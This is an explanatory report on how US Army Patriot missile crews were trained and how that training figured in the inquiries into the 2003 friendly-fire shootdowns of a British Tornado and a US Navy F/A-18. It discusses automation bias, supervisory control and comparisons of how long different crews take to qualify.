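# Training and Experience of Crews Who Operate Automated Weapons

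## What the crew of an automated air defence system does

An automated air defence system finds aircraft and missiles by radar, sorts them by computer into friendly and hostile, and can fire interceptor missiles at the hostile ones with little or no human action. Patriot, the US Army's main system of this kind, entered service in 1984. In semi-automatic mode, it recommends an engagement and fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Both modes rely on a small crew at the consoles to catch the computer's mistakes.

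Whether a crew can do its job depends partly on the equipment and partly on how the Army has prepared its members. That preparation drew attention after the 2003 Iraq war, in which Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory concluded that the crews had too little training and experience for their job.

### The unit and its people

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual from the system's early years, describes the firing battery, the unit that launches the missiles. A battery has one radar, a power plant, a set of radio masts, up to eight launchers and an engagement control station, which is a weatherproof shelter on the back of a five-ton truck. The radar steers its beam electronically instead of rotating its antenna, and it does work that took nine radars in older systems. During the air battle, the crew runs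 the radar and launchers remotely from the control station, the only part of the battery with people in it.

In 1987, each launcher carried four missiles. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later Army manual, a launcher holds sixteen of the newer PAC-3 missiles, which destroy a target by hitting it instead of exploding nearby. With eight launchers loaded this way, one truck controls 128 missiles.

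Three people work in the truck. A tactical control officer and an enlisted tactical control assistant sit at the two display consoles, and a third soldier runs the radios. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT, took the division of labour from a newspaper interview: the officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, while the assistant helps with information on the tracks and fires the missile. (A track is the computer's running record of one object that the radar is following.)

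A battalion, which had six batteries in 1987, has its own control station above them, called the information and coordination central. It resembles a battery's control station but has no radar or launchers. A tactical director and an assistant sit there on either side of a panel that shows the state of every battery. They pass information and orders between the batteries and higher headquarters. A decision to fire may therefore involve four people at consoles in two shelters, as well as whoever is on the line from the brigade.

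*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) calls the work at these consoles "air battle operations". It distinguishes this work from jobs such as packing up, moving and setting up the equipment, which follow a fixed order of steps. Air battle operations often have no fixed order, and several sequences of action may lead to the same result.

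### One engagement, in two modes

When an aircraft enters the airspace that a battery is watching, the radar detects it, starts a track and passes the data to the weapon control computer in the truck. The software labels the object friendly, hostile or unknown, based partly on an electronic challenge to which a friendly aircraft should reply with the right code.

This is the first point where a person can change the outcome. The officer can have the crew challenge the aircraft again, call up its flight history on the display, or ask the battalion and other sources, such as radar aircraft, what they know about it. How much the crew contributes depends on the system's settings, since the U.S. Army gave Patriot an automatic and a manual mode for identification, separate from the two modes for engagement.

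Next, the computer works out which hostile tracks are threatening and in what order to engage them, and displays the result on the consoles. The two engagement modes differ from this point. In semi-automatic mode, the computer waits, and the officer can authorise the engagement, refuse it or look for more information. The computer sends the launcher instructions to fire only after an operator gives the command.

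In automatic mode, the computer carries out the same steps without waiting for the crew. The crew watches, and the missile launches unless someone intervenes. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), a manual for tactical directors and tactical control officers, among others, states that the operator can override any automatic engagement decision. In either mode, an operator can also abort the missile in flight.

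On paper, a person can intervene at identification, at the decision to fire and during the flight, whichever mode is on. The mode determines what happens when the crew is slow, confused or looking elsewhere. Hawley (2017), an Army Research Laboratory engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, describes automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* as mostly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points". An operator can halt an engagement but can do little to adjust the logic that produced it.

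Bertuccelli gives rough times for an engagement against a ballistic missile. Radar and outside sensors take about 20 seconds to report the launch. The officer and assistant then take 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, the predicted point of impact and the identity of the target. Selecting a launcher and loading the missile's data takes another 20 seconds. Patriot therefore launches its own missile 50 to 100 seconds after the enemy launch, while the Iraqi missiles flew for three to seven minutes. These times are a student's estimates, not measurements. Of the three steps, the crew performs only the verification, which it can cut short when in a hurry.

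### Where the automatic mode came from

Patriot's designers seem to have borrowed the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic missile system, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Hawley recalls asking a systems engineer at the main contractor where the engagement logic came from, and the engineer replied that they had adapted it from Safeguard. The evidence is one remembered conversation, but Safeguard was clearly similar by Hawley's account, since the computer controlled the battle once someone gave the go-ahead.

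That made sense for Safeguard, which was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where hesitating was far more dangerous than firing by mistake. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles may all be flying at once, so the computer has many more chances to misidentify a track. Hawley calls the engagement logic "brittle" in this setting, meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

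When Patriot entered service, the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. From 1988, as the threat changed, it upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability against short-range ballistic missiles, and in the Gulf War of 1991 crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds. Hawley thinks such an engagement is too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. By Bertuccelli's figures, a crew might just have time to approve a single shot, but would not have time to check each missile in a saturation attack, in which many arrive together. Hawley is critical of Patriot but accepts that defending against such an attack requires a high level of automation. The difficulty is that a battery defending against missiles still has friendly aircraft overhead.

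### From operator to supervisor

Engineers call the work of an automated air defence crew supervisory control, in which a person monitors and directs a computer that runs the process, instead of running it by hand. The idea goes back to Thomas Sheridan's work on spacecraft. Radio signals take so long to reach a distant spacecraft that controllers on the ground cannot steer it moment by moment, so Sheridan proposed dividing control between them and a computer on board.

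Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, applied this body of theory to air defence. They reproduce Sheridan's scale of ten levels of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator altogether. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At the sixth, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes fit these two levels fairly well. The modes are only one level apart, but the difference is large for the operator. Hawley and colleagues class the switch from semi-automatic to automatic as "trading" control rather than sharing it, because the computer takes over the task and the operator has to decide when to take it back.

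They also use a classification by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen to help explain what is left for the supervisor. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised action that needs no thought. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule. Knowledge-based behaviour is working out what to do when no rule fits. Automation takes over most skill-based behaviour and much rule-based behaviour, leaving the supervisor with knowledge-based work and long stretches of watching.

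Three terms describe what can go wrong in such a job. *Vigilance* is sustained attention to a display on which little happens for long periods. An officer whose vigilance has lapsed does not notice an unusual track. *Situation awareness*, in the psychologist Mica Endsley's definition, means perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An officer with poor situation awareness notices the track but cannot tell what it is. *Automation bias* is unwarranted reliance on what an automated system reports or recommends. An officer with automation bias does not check or act on available evidence that the computer is wrong. These problems overlap in practice, but a remedy for one may not help with another. A louder alarm might regain the attention of an officer whose vigilance has lapsed, but it would probably make an officer with automation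 bias more certain that the computer was right.

### Less skill, or more?

Hawley counts the belief that automated systems need less skilled crews among the most common myths about automation. His 2005 report with Mares and Giammanco traces this optimism to designers who have little background in human performance and assume that automation is beneficial in itself. In 1987 the U.S. Army presented Patriot as needing fewer people than other systems of its class, but that claim was about the size of the crew, not its skill.

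Those descriptions come from critics, and the developers' expectation has some merit. Patriot's computer follows the tracks, ranks the threats and guides the missiles, so the crew does not have to learn to do these tasks by hand. A short course in operating the console may well be enough for an engagement that goes as planned. The dispute is about engagements that do not go as planned.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the other side. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. She pointed out that a designer who considers human operators unreliable, and so automates as much as possible, still leaves people the tasks he could not work out how to automate. These are mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

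Bainbridge argues that monitoring an automatic plant leaves operators poorly prepared to take over from it. Skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent months watching the plant may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people quickly retrieve only what they retrieve often. They build up this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so they do not retain classroom theory without practice. An operator in active control also has a mental picture of what the process is doing and is about to do. This picture takes time to form, and Bainbridge notes that plant operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to develop it. Someone who must suddenly take over has no such picture. Operators take over when something has gone wrong and the usual actions may not work, so they need more than average skill even though lack of practice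 has left them with less.

Monitoring is also hard for people to do well. Citing experiments from the 1940s, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plant owners install a computer because it makes decisions better and faster than a person, so a person asked to check those decisions can only judge whether the results look acceptable. That requires knowing what acceptable results look like.

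She added that the first generation of supervisors had once run the process by hand and were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. She also wrote that the automated systems that work best may need the greatest investment in training, because they so rarely need a person.

Only part of this applies to Patriot. The loss of manual dexterity hardly matters, because no tactical control officer ever steered one of its missiles by hand. The point about knowledge applies better. It takes judgment to tell an airliner from a bomber, or a real missile from a false track, by its speed, height, route and the reports of other units, and an officer who lets the computer label every track gets no practice at it. In air defence, the people who relied on older skills would be those who had learned on Hawk, Patriot's less automated predecessor.

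Bainbridge was mostly concerned that people would lose skills they already had. The psychologist Gary Klein, in a 2003 book that Hawley and colleagues summarise, went further and described three ways in which "smart" technology blocks expertise. It can disable experts by filtering out the details they would have used to recognise a situation. It can slow the learning of beginners, who never see those details and so cannot learn to associate them with what follows. It can also teach habits that hinder later learning, because people who receive finished answers from a machine become passive and stop searching for themselves. If Klein is right, time at an automated console is poor training for supervising it, and a unit cannot count on experience alone to make up for a short course. This leads Hawley and colleagues to ask whether crews should first learn the work on less automated equipment,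 a question they leave open.

The 2005 report draws on research on expert performance in other fields to explain why training could help with problems of human attention. Highly skilled people can maintain their situation awareness with less effort than beginners, and they recover it faster after an interruption. That would matter a great deal to a crew with a minute to decide.

Some people who agree about the problem still doubt this solution. Bainbridge herself pointed out that a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and concluded that training must teach general strategies, not set responses. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her idea to their own profession. They call a solution that makes its problem worse an "irony", and use the word for human factors engineering's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

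*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisits the argument through case studies from three fields and finds that technology has become faster and more reliable while the ironies remain. Hawley wrote a first version of his paper on Patriot, *The Human Side of Automation*, in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns, and an Army investigator later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. But the Army did not publish the paper until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check how specific its warning was in 1992.

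Hawley acknowledges that specialists in human factors are very good at predicting the kinds of error a system will produce but very weak at predicting when or how often those errors will occur. A commander who has read Bainbridge and Klein can expect that some crew will one day accept a false track, but he cannot work out from them whether it will happen once in fifty engagements or once in five thousand, or how much another six months of training would reduce the rate.

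## What inquiries found after Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged eleven targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The three people aboard the two aircraft died. The Royal Air Force, the US Army and US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, each investigated. A panel of Pentagon advisers and a team from the Army Research Laboratory examined Patriot's performance more broadly. The inquiries agreed on most of the facts, but not on how much the crews' training contributed to the deaths.

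### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, after a mission over Iraq. The fullest public account of its loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display that indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so the crew had reason to think their own radar was the target. They challenged the track electronically, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen instantly.

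The RAF board identified eight contributory factors, most of which did not concern the crew's skill. Patriot's computer recognises an anti-radiation missile partly by how it flies. The programmed criteria covered the many types of these missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met those criteria. The board thought they should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq.

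The electronic challenge should have corrected the error. Aircraft answer it with identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which has several modes. Mode 4 is encrypted, while Mode 1 is an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Ground crew found the Tornado's Mode 4 working before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try Mode 1 because it did not have the codes loaded, although if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

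The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached the battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as friendly with that picture. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The planners who wrote the return procedures for aircraft had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

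The board's findings covered both training and firing doctrine. Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The board described this crew as "fully trained", but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on those specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

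It is unclear how long they could have waited. The RAF board said they had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it, gives less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, such as the time from the symbol's first appearance and the time from the computer's recommendation, but neither source explains its figure. The difference matters for training because a crew with a minute could call the neighbouring battery and watch the track for a change of course, while a crew with ten seconds could do little more than accept or refuse the computer's answer.

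Central Command published its conclusion in May 2004, the same month as the British summary. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF. They found that the crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board also accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted those rules among the causes.

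### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. Hawley writes that they apparently wanted a "second look" before anything fired. The computer could still process a track for engagement, but no missile would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying past Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that White had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence from Central Command's summary. A Patriot battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's information and coordination central, where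 the staff also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front line, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made operators in all three places more confident in the identification, and the second battery launched two interceptors.

In Hawley's later account, the tactical director at the battalion meant only to prepare for an engagement when giving the order "Bring your launchers to ready". But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush.

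The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch, which suggests a deliberate decision. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation as saying the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better. Central Command also found that the soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but its public summary did not explain how.

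Accounts also disagree about what was on the screens. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook an aircraft for a missile, and Hawley described the event that way in 2007. By 2017 he was attributing the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar, with no missile present. In this account, the PAC-3 interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

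If he is right, the crew had to tell a real track from a false one, rather than a friendly aircraft from a missile, and a working IFF set on White's aircraft might not have helped. If the same interference affected both batteries, their agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed.

Both kinds of error seem to have occurred during the war. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who lived with a Patriot battery, described "spurious targets" on the displays. Some corresponded to nothing in the sky, and others were US aircraft that the system had misidentified as incoming ballistic missiles.

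A third incident, on 24 March, killed nobody. A US F-16 pilot believed that a Patriot radar had targeted him and fired at it, damaging the radar. According to *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and the system had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy. If so, nobody was supervising the battery at the time, regardless of how well the crew had been trained.

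After White's death, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, took away the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles during the war.

### General Vane's question

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, e-mailed the Army Research Laboratory to ask how to establish vigilance at the proper time in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried that operators were not vigilant, did not take in what their displays showed and trusted the automation absolutely. Hawley led the study that followed, which became known as the Patriot Vigilance project.

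Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where, in Hawley's words, such incidents were "almost inevitable". He did not want another reconstruction of the two shootdowns, which the boards of inquiry had already done. The team worked on the question for most of the summer and autumn of 2004, using published methods for case studies and for investigating human error. They read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot crews training and operating. They briefed Vane in October.

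This method gave the team access to secret evidence and a close view of how the Army prepared its crews. But Hawley does not report any interviews with the crews that fired, or any comparison between them and crews that had faced false tracks and held their fire. Also, the training the team watched took place more than a year after the war.

The resulting causal model starts with what Hawley calls undisciplined automation. Patriot's designers automated functions without due regard for the effect on operators, and left them the kind of residual tasks that Bainbridge had described. During design and testing, the developers paid little explicit attention to what those tasks were, whether people could reasonably do them, how to train people for them, or how reliable the crew and computer would be together.

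A series of operational tests before the war had shown the Army that Patriot's engagement logic could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the Army did not include warnings about it in training courses, tactics or units' operating procedures. It assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could. A briefing by the Army's lessons-learned centre, obtained by Government Executive in July 2003, supports part of this. In it, the centre acknowledged that exercises in the region had already shown that the system positively identified too few aircraft. That problem lay mostly in electronic identification, not in the software that sorts aircraft from missiles.

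A culture of trusting the system made the problem worse. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, its users came to value "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", and they continued to believe that the computer would not confuse aircraft with missiles. This is the best-supported part of the model, because the RAF board described the training in nearly the same words, though without the phrase "without question", and the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, also found that operators had learned to trust the software.

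Units practised air battle operations much as they practised setting up the equipment, by mastering a routine. The inquiry reports criticised this as "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Evaluators also graded crews on the drills, so crews that did well thought they were ready for combat. Hawley borrows the term "experiosclerosis" for the condition of people who mistake skill at routines for competence.

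Another part of the model is that the Army's assignment practices tended to put inexperienced people in the key positions in the battery's control station and at the battalion. The published inquiries offer little independent support for this. The Register (2004) repeated a description of the British inquiry as a picture of "inexperienced US troops", but the inquiry's official summary contains no finding about the crew's experience. The lessons-learned briefing concluded instead that the control officers' skills in keeping track of all aircraft had weakened during twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles. Even an officer with years in the job could have that problem. Evidence about how long crews served has to come from personnel and training records.

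In the diagram, all these conditions lead to the last box, automation bias. The team was careful not to put much blame on the crews. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that they had done what the Army trained them to do and what its culture rewarded.

The model is a plausible account of how such a mistake became possible. It cannot explain why the mistakes happened on those two nights and in those batteries, because the same training, culture and software applied to the roughly 40 US batteries in the war, and nearly all of them shot down no friendly aircraft. Hawley acknowledges that the model is broad and conceptual, not a step-by-step account of what the operators did.

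### What the boards recommended

The Army board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" to put in the hands of crews "trained to such a limited standard", and urged the Army to reconsider the level of expertise that the system required. The RAF board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained. The two findings are compatible because the crew had met the Army's standard, which the Army board thought was too low.

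Hawley's team recommended to Vane that the Army re-examine its automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers, not the system, made the firing decisions. The team also recommended developing more effective crews and command teams. Hawley later explained that they had deliberately written "expertise" instead of "training". By expertise they meant the ability to think critically about a developing situation, using extensive technical and tactical knowledge. They believed that a longer course of the existing kind would not provide this ability, which takes practice focused on the job, suitable experience, coaching from experts and, above all, time.

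The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, but Hawley published two of its recommendations. The board wanted Patriot to move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, in which operators are aware of engagements and control them. It also wanted better training and simulations to support this change in the operators' role, including "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

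Hawley thinks these recommendations reinforce his own. The board's task force finished its work in June 2004, four months before he briefed Vane, so it was not repeating his conclusions. But both groups drew on the same events, and the task force heard from the same Army community. One of its briefings on training came from the office that managed the Army's requirements for Patriot, which later asked Hawley's team for a second phase of research.

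### Two shootdowns in eleven engagements

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements, a rate of 18%, which Hawley reports as unacceptable. The figure is very imprecise because there were so few cases. If each engagement were an independent trial with the same risk of error, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. The engagements were not fully independent, since the batteries used the same software in the same theatre and commanders changed the procedures after the first mistake. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* seems to count the F-16 as well, which gives three attacks on friendly targets in twelve uses, or 25%.

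The choice of denominator matters even more. The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in range of some 60 Patriot batteries from several countries, so the batteries may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. There was about one shootdown per 20,500 sorties. The 18% figure also depends on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Patriot had engaged ninety ballistic missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up about 2% of engagements, even if the crews were no better.

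A commander deciding how far to trust a Patriot launch needs to know what share of launches hit friendly aircraft, and a pilot needs to know the risk per flight. Judging the crews requires knowing how often they faced a false or misclassified track and correctly held fire, which the public summaries don't report. If spurious tracks were as familiar as Riggs's account suggests, the crews must have rejected many of them.

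The evidence is also uneven. The public knows the Army board's criticism of training mainly through phrases that Hawley quotes from classified reports, without their context, to support his own model. The wording of his quotations sometimes changes, as when he quoted Vane in 2007 as complaining of "absolute trust in automation", but in the 2011 article the trust was "unwarranted". The Defense Science Board, which had access to the classified material, warned that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes".

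The Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because he had not aborted the engagement, although it judged that he had enough evidence to do so after the launch. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias, and the timing supports him. White's father told reporters that less than ten seconds passed between when his son saw the launch and when his aircraft was destroyed. In that time, the director would have had to realise that missiles had launched without his intending it, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and have the battery destroy the missiles. Central Command announced in December 2004 that nobody would face disciplinary action.

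Hawley's explanation is open to a similar objection. He already knew the outcome, he was working for a general who thought it nearly inevitable, and he had long warned against automatic mode. An investigator in this position is likely to find the causes he expects. Hawley's best defence is his 1992 paper, which made its prediction before the shootdowns and so could not have been influenced by hindsight. However, the paper could not show how much each cause contributed to them.

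### The case for blaming something other than training

In the Tornado's case, the evidence points most strongly to a failure of IFF. The RAF board stated that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the engagement. It made no such claim for better training, and no training of a Patriot crew would have repaired a dead transponder. The Defense Science Board listed the very poor performance of Mode 4 first among the shortfalls it found, and was puzzled that the Pentagon had never fixed a weakness so familiar from exercises. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that joint tests in the early 1990s had already found communications problems in identifying friends and foes. Aircraft transponders could also jam when too many units challenged them at once.

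There is a case for blaming the software in both shootdowns, because each crew was reacting to a computer that showed a missile where there was none. In their first report, Hawley and colleagues attributed the friendly fire to track misclassification. In April 2003, the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* was already reporting concerns that the system was too complex and too poorly tested to deploy. When the Defense Science Board's findings came out, a spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the findings confirmed the system had performed as designed. That may well be true, but it does little to defend the system if the design was unsuited to the war.

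The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, when most of what the radar detects is hostile. In Iraq, friendly aircraft flew over 4,000 sorties for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. If the software had misclassified only one friendly sortie in 5,000 as a missile, a rate chosen purely for illustration, it would have produced about eight false missiles over the campaign, alongside the nine real ones. Almost half the missile symbols would then have been wrong, even though the software classified about 99.98% of friendly flights correctly. A crew that trusted the symbol because the computer was nearly always right would have made a reasonable mistake.

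A third argument is that the command arrangements left batteries too isolated. The Defense Science Board observed that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, because the links that should have given it a shared air picture were missing or worked poorly. The battery that shot down the Tornado was a clear example. The lessons-learned briefing advised that "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". Government Executive took this as advice against automatic operation, but the RAF board used "autonomous" for a battery working apart from its battalion, and the briefing may have meant the same. The Army later tried a larger command post, modelled on the combat centres of Navy ships, because it believed two people in a van could no longer run engagements by themselves.

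In the F/A-18 case, the launchers were on standby and the system was in automatic mode, so an order to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to fire. Commanders had introduced this arrangement after the Tornado's loss, which left the battalion less than two weeks to practise with it. A tactical director who understood the automatic mode thoroughly might still have recognised the danger. But it would have been safer to avoid the arrangement, and the Army later gave Patriot a control that requires an operator's consent to each engagement.

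Defenders of the training explanation can still reply that a supervisor is there to catch equipment failures. If the Army had taught the crew that shot down the Tornado that descending aircraft could look like anti-radiation missiles, that Iraq posed a narrower threat than the software was designed for, and that IFF often failed, they might have held their fire for a few more seconds. The RAF board thought that a delay would probably have prevented the shootdown. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have led to the loss of the radar and perhaps the crew's deaths. Better training could have taught them how likely a false alarm was, but they would still have had to choose between firing and waiting.

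The causes are too intertwined to assign each a share of the blame. The software misclassified the Tornado, the aircraft's IFF stayed silent and the crew fired without waiting. Removing any one of these factors would probably have saved the aircraft. The factors also influenced one another, since the missing communications equipment may have made it harder for the battery to obtain its Mode 1 codes. Caplin (2004), the junior British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

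Calling something a training problem can also deflect blame from the equipment. When Hawley's team reviewed two decades of Patriot test reports, they found that evaluators had noticed many of the same difficulties with human performance. These were usually played down as isolated training issues that units could fix later, and most were never fixed. In its public response to the shootdowns, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the U.S. Army instead listed new satellite radios for battalions, better identification software and updated tactics. It announced no change in training and said Patriot's operators already received "extensive training in a highly realistic, joint service environment".

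## How much training and experience Patriot crews were given

After the shootdowns, the Army described its Patriot operators' training as extensive without saying how long it lasted. But Hawley later wrote in *Patriot Wars* that the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War, and still had not fully corrected this in 2017. If so, the Army prepared its crews less while Patriot's new role against ballistic missiles made their job harder.

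### Did experience fall after 1991?

Hawley gives no figures for the decline. To demonstrate it, he would need the ranks of crew members, their time in post and the length of their courses from before and after the war. He saw first-hand how the Army prepared crews at the start and end of the period, but he was working on other things for most of it. His air defence project ended in late 1992, and his account of Patriot resumes with General Vane's e-mail in 2004. For the years between, he presumably relied on documents and other people's memories.

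Hawley's 2007 review points to a slightly different history. He calls the practice of assigning inexperienced people to key positions "traditional", which suggests that it began before 1991. He also writes that training and personnel practices did not change as crews gradually became supervisors. On that account, crews' preparation could have become inadequate without the Army cutting it, because the job came to require more.

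Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)*, a study for the Pentagon, also write that training did not keep pace with the equipment. Over more than twenty years of upgrades, they write, the Army greatly increased what Patriot could do but only marginally increased what its operators could do. The Army's analysis of the air battle task, which divided it into 10 steps and 109 sub-steps, also fell behind the equipment. They describe a marginal increase in training, however, rather than a reduction. Their chapter draws heavily on Hawley's papers, so it is not an independent check on him.

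Both versions could be true, since crews could have lost experience while their courses stayed the same length. For example, as people who had learned air defence on Hawk retired or moved to staff jobs, the average crew would have known less even if nobody had decided to change anything.

The best measurements of crews from before the war come from RAND, a research institute. In 1988 and 1989, its researchers tested nearly all the Army's enlisted Patriot operators in four simulated air battles and gave them a written test of tactical procedures. Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, reported that aptitude had the most consistent effect on performance, followed by operator and unit experience. Scores on the same test from the late 1990s would show whether crews had become worse. Without them, Hawley's claim is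 plausible testimony from a well-placed witness, but we can't tell how large the decline was.

### Three possible reasons

One possible reason for a decline is that the Army thought automated systems took less skill to operate. Brooks and colleagues write that the Army relied on automated procedures to make up for the shortfall in training. The timing also fits, since trust in Patriot grew after the Gulf War. However, neither they nor Hawley identifies a decision to shorten a course or accept less experienced operators because the computer would compensate.

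Budget cuts may also have limited crews' training and experience. The active Army shrank by about a third during the 1990s, after the end of the Cold War, and smaller budgets could have meant shorter courses, fewer exercises and fewer experienced sergeants. But the overall reduction does not show what happened to Patriot units in particular. Hawley and colleagues do complain that the Army fits courses into a fixed amount of time, regardless of how long people take to learn the work, but they present this as a general habit of Army training, not as a result of the cuts.

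The third is that personnel rules moved people out of crews before they became good at the job. This has the best evidence, because Hawley's team saw it happening. Hawley's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal describes constant turnover in Patriot units. Some of it came from supporting two wars and some from routine moves, but he attributes "a considerable amount" to the normal workings of the Army's personnel system. He thinks operators need several years of full-time effort to become even competent journeymen, and that the system makes it hard to keep them in one position that long.

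The team observed this turnover from 2004 onwards, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq came too late to explain a decline in the 1990s. If the personnel rules were as traditional as Hawley's 2007 review implies, they explain why crews had little experience, but not why they would have had less than before.

The causes need different remedies. More money could pay for a longer course, and better evidence about Patriot's errors might persuade commanders that automation does not replace skill. Neither would help much if the Army moved trained operators to other jobs after a year.

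### The 2006 comparison

There is better evidence about how much training crews received at a given time than about how that amount changed. For their 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues asked experts how long it took someone with no Patriot training to qualify for a seat in the control station. They compared the answers with the equivalent times for Israeli Patriot crews and for Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controllers who direct aircraft flying between airports.

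| Position | Time to qualify | What the time consists of |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months | About 4 months of Patriot training in the officers' basic course, then as little as 4 months on the job |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant (enlisted) | About 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as 4 months on the job |
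| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months | Courses as an assistant and then as an officer, with long periods in a unit between them |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at the FAA's academy, then 2 to 3 years of apprenticeship |

By these figures, the Israeli officer takes almost four times as long to qualify as the American one, but part of that time is spent in units between courses. A soldier starts with four months of training, then spends between four months and a year observing in the control station and doing other jobs in the battery. After two more months of training, the soldier qualifies as a full control assistant. The best sergeants go on to seven months of officer courses, followed by a year in a unit, where they train on simulators but do not join the crews that answer real alerts. They finish with two months of training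 in tactics.

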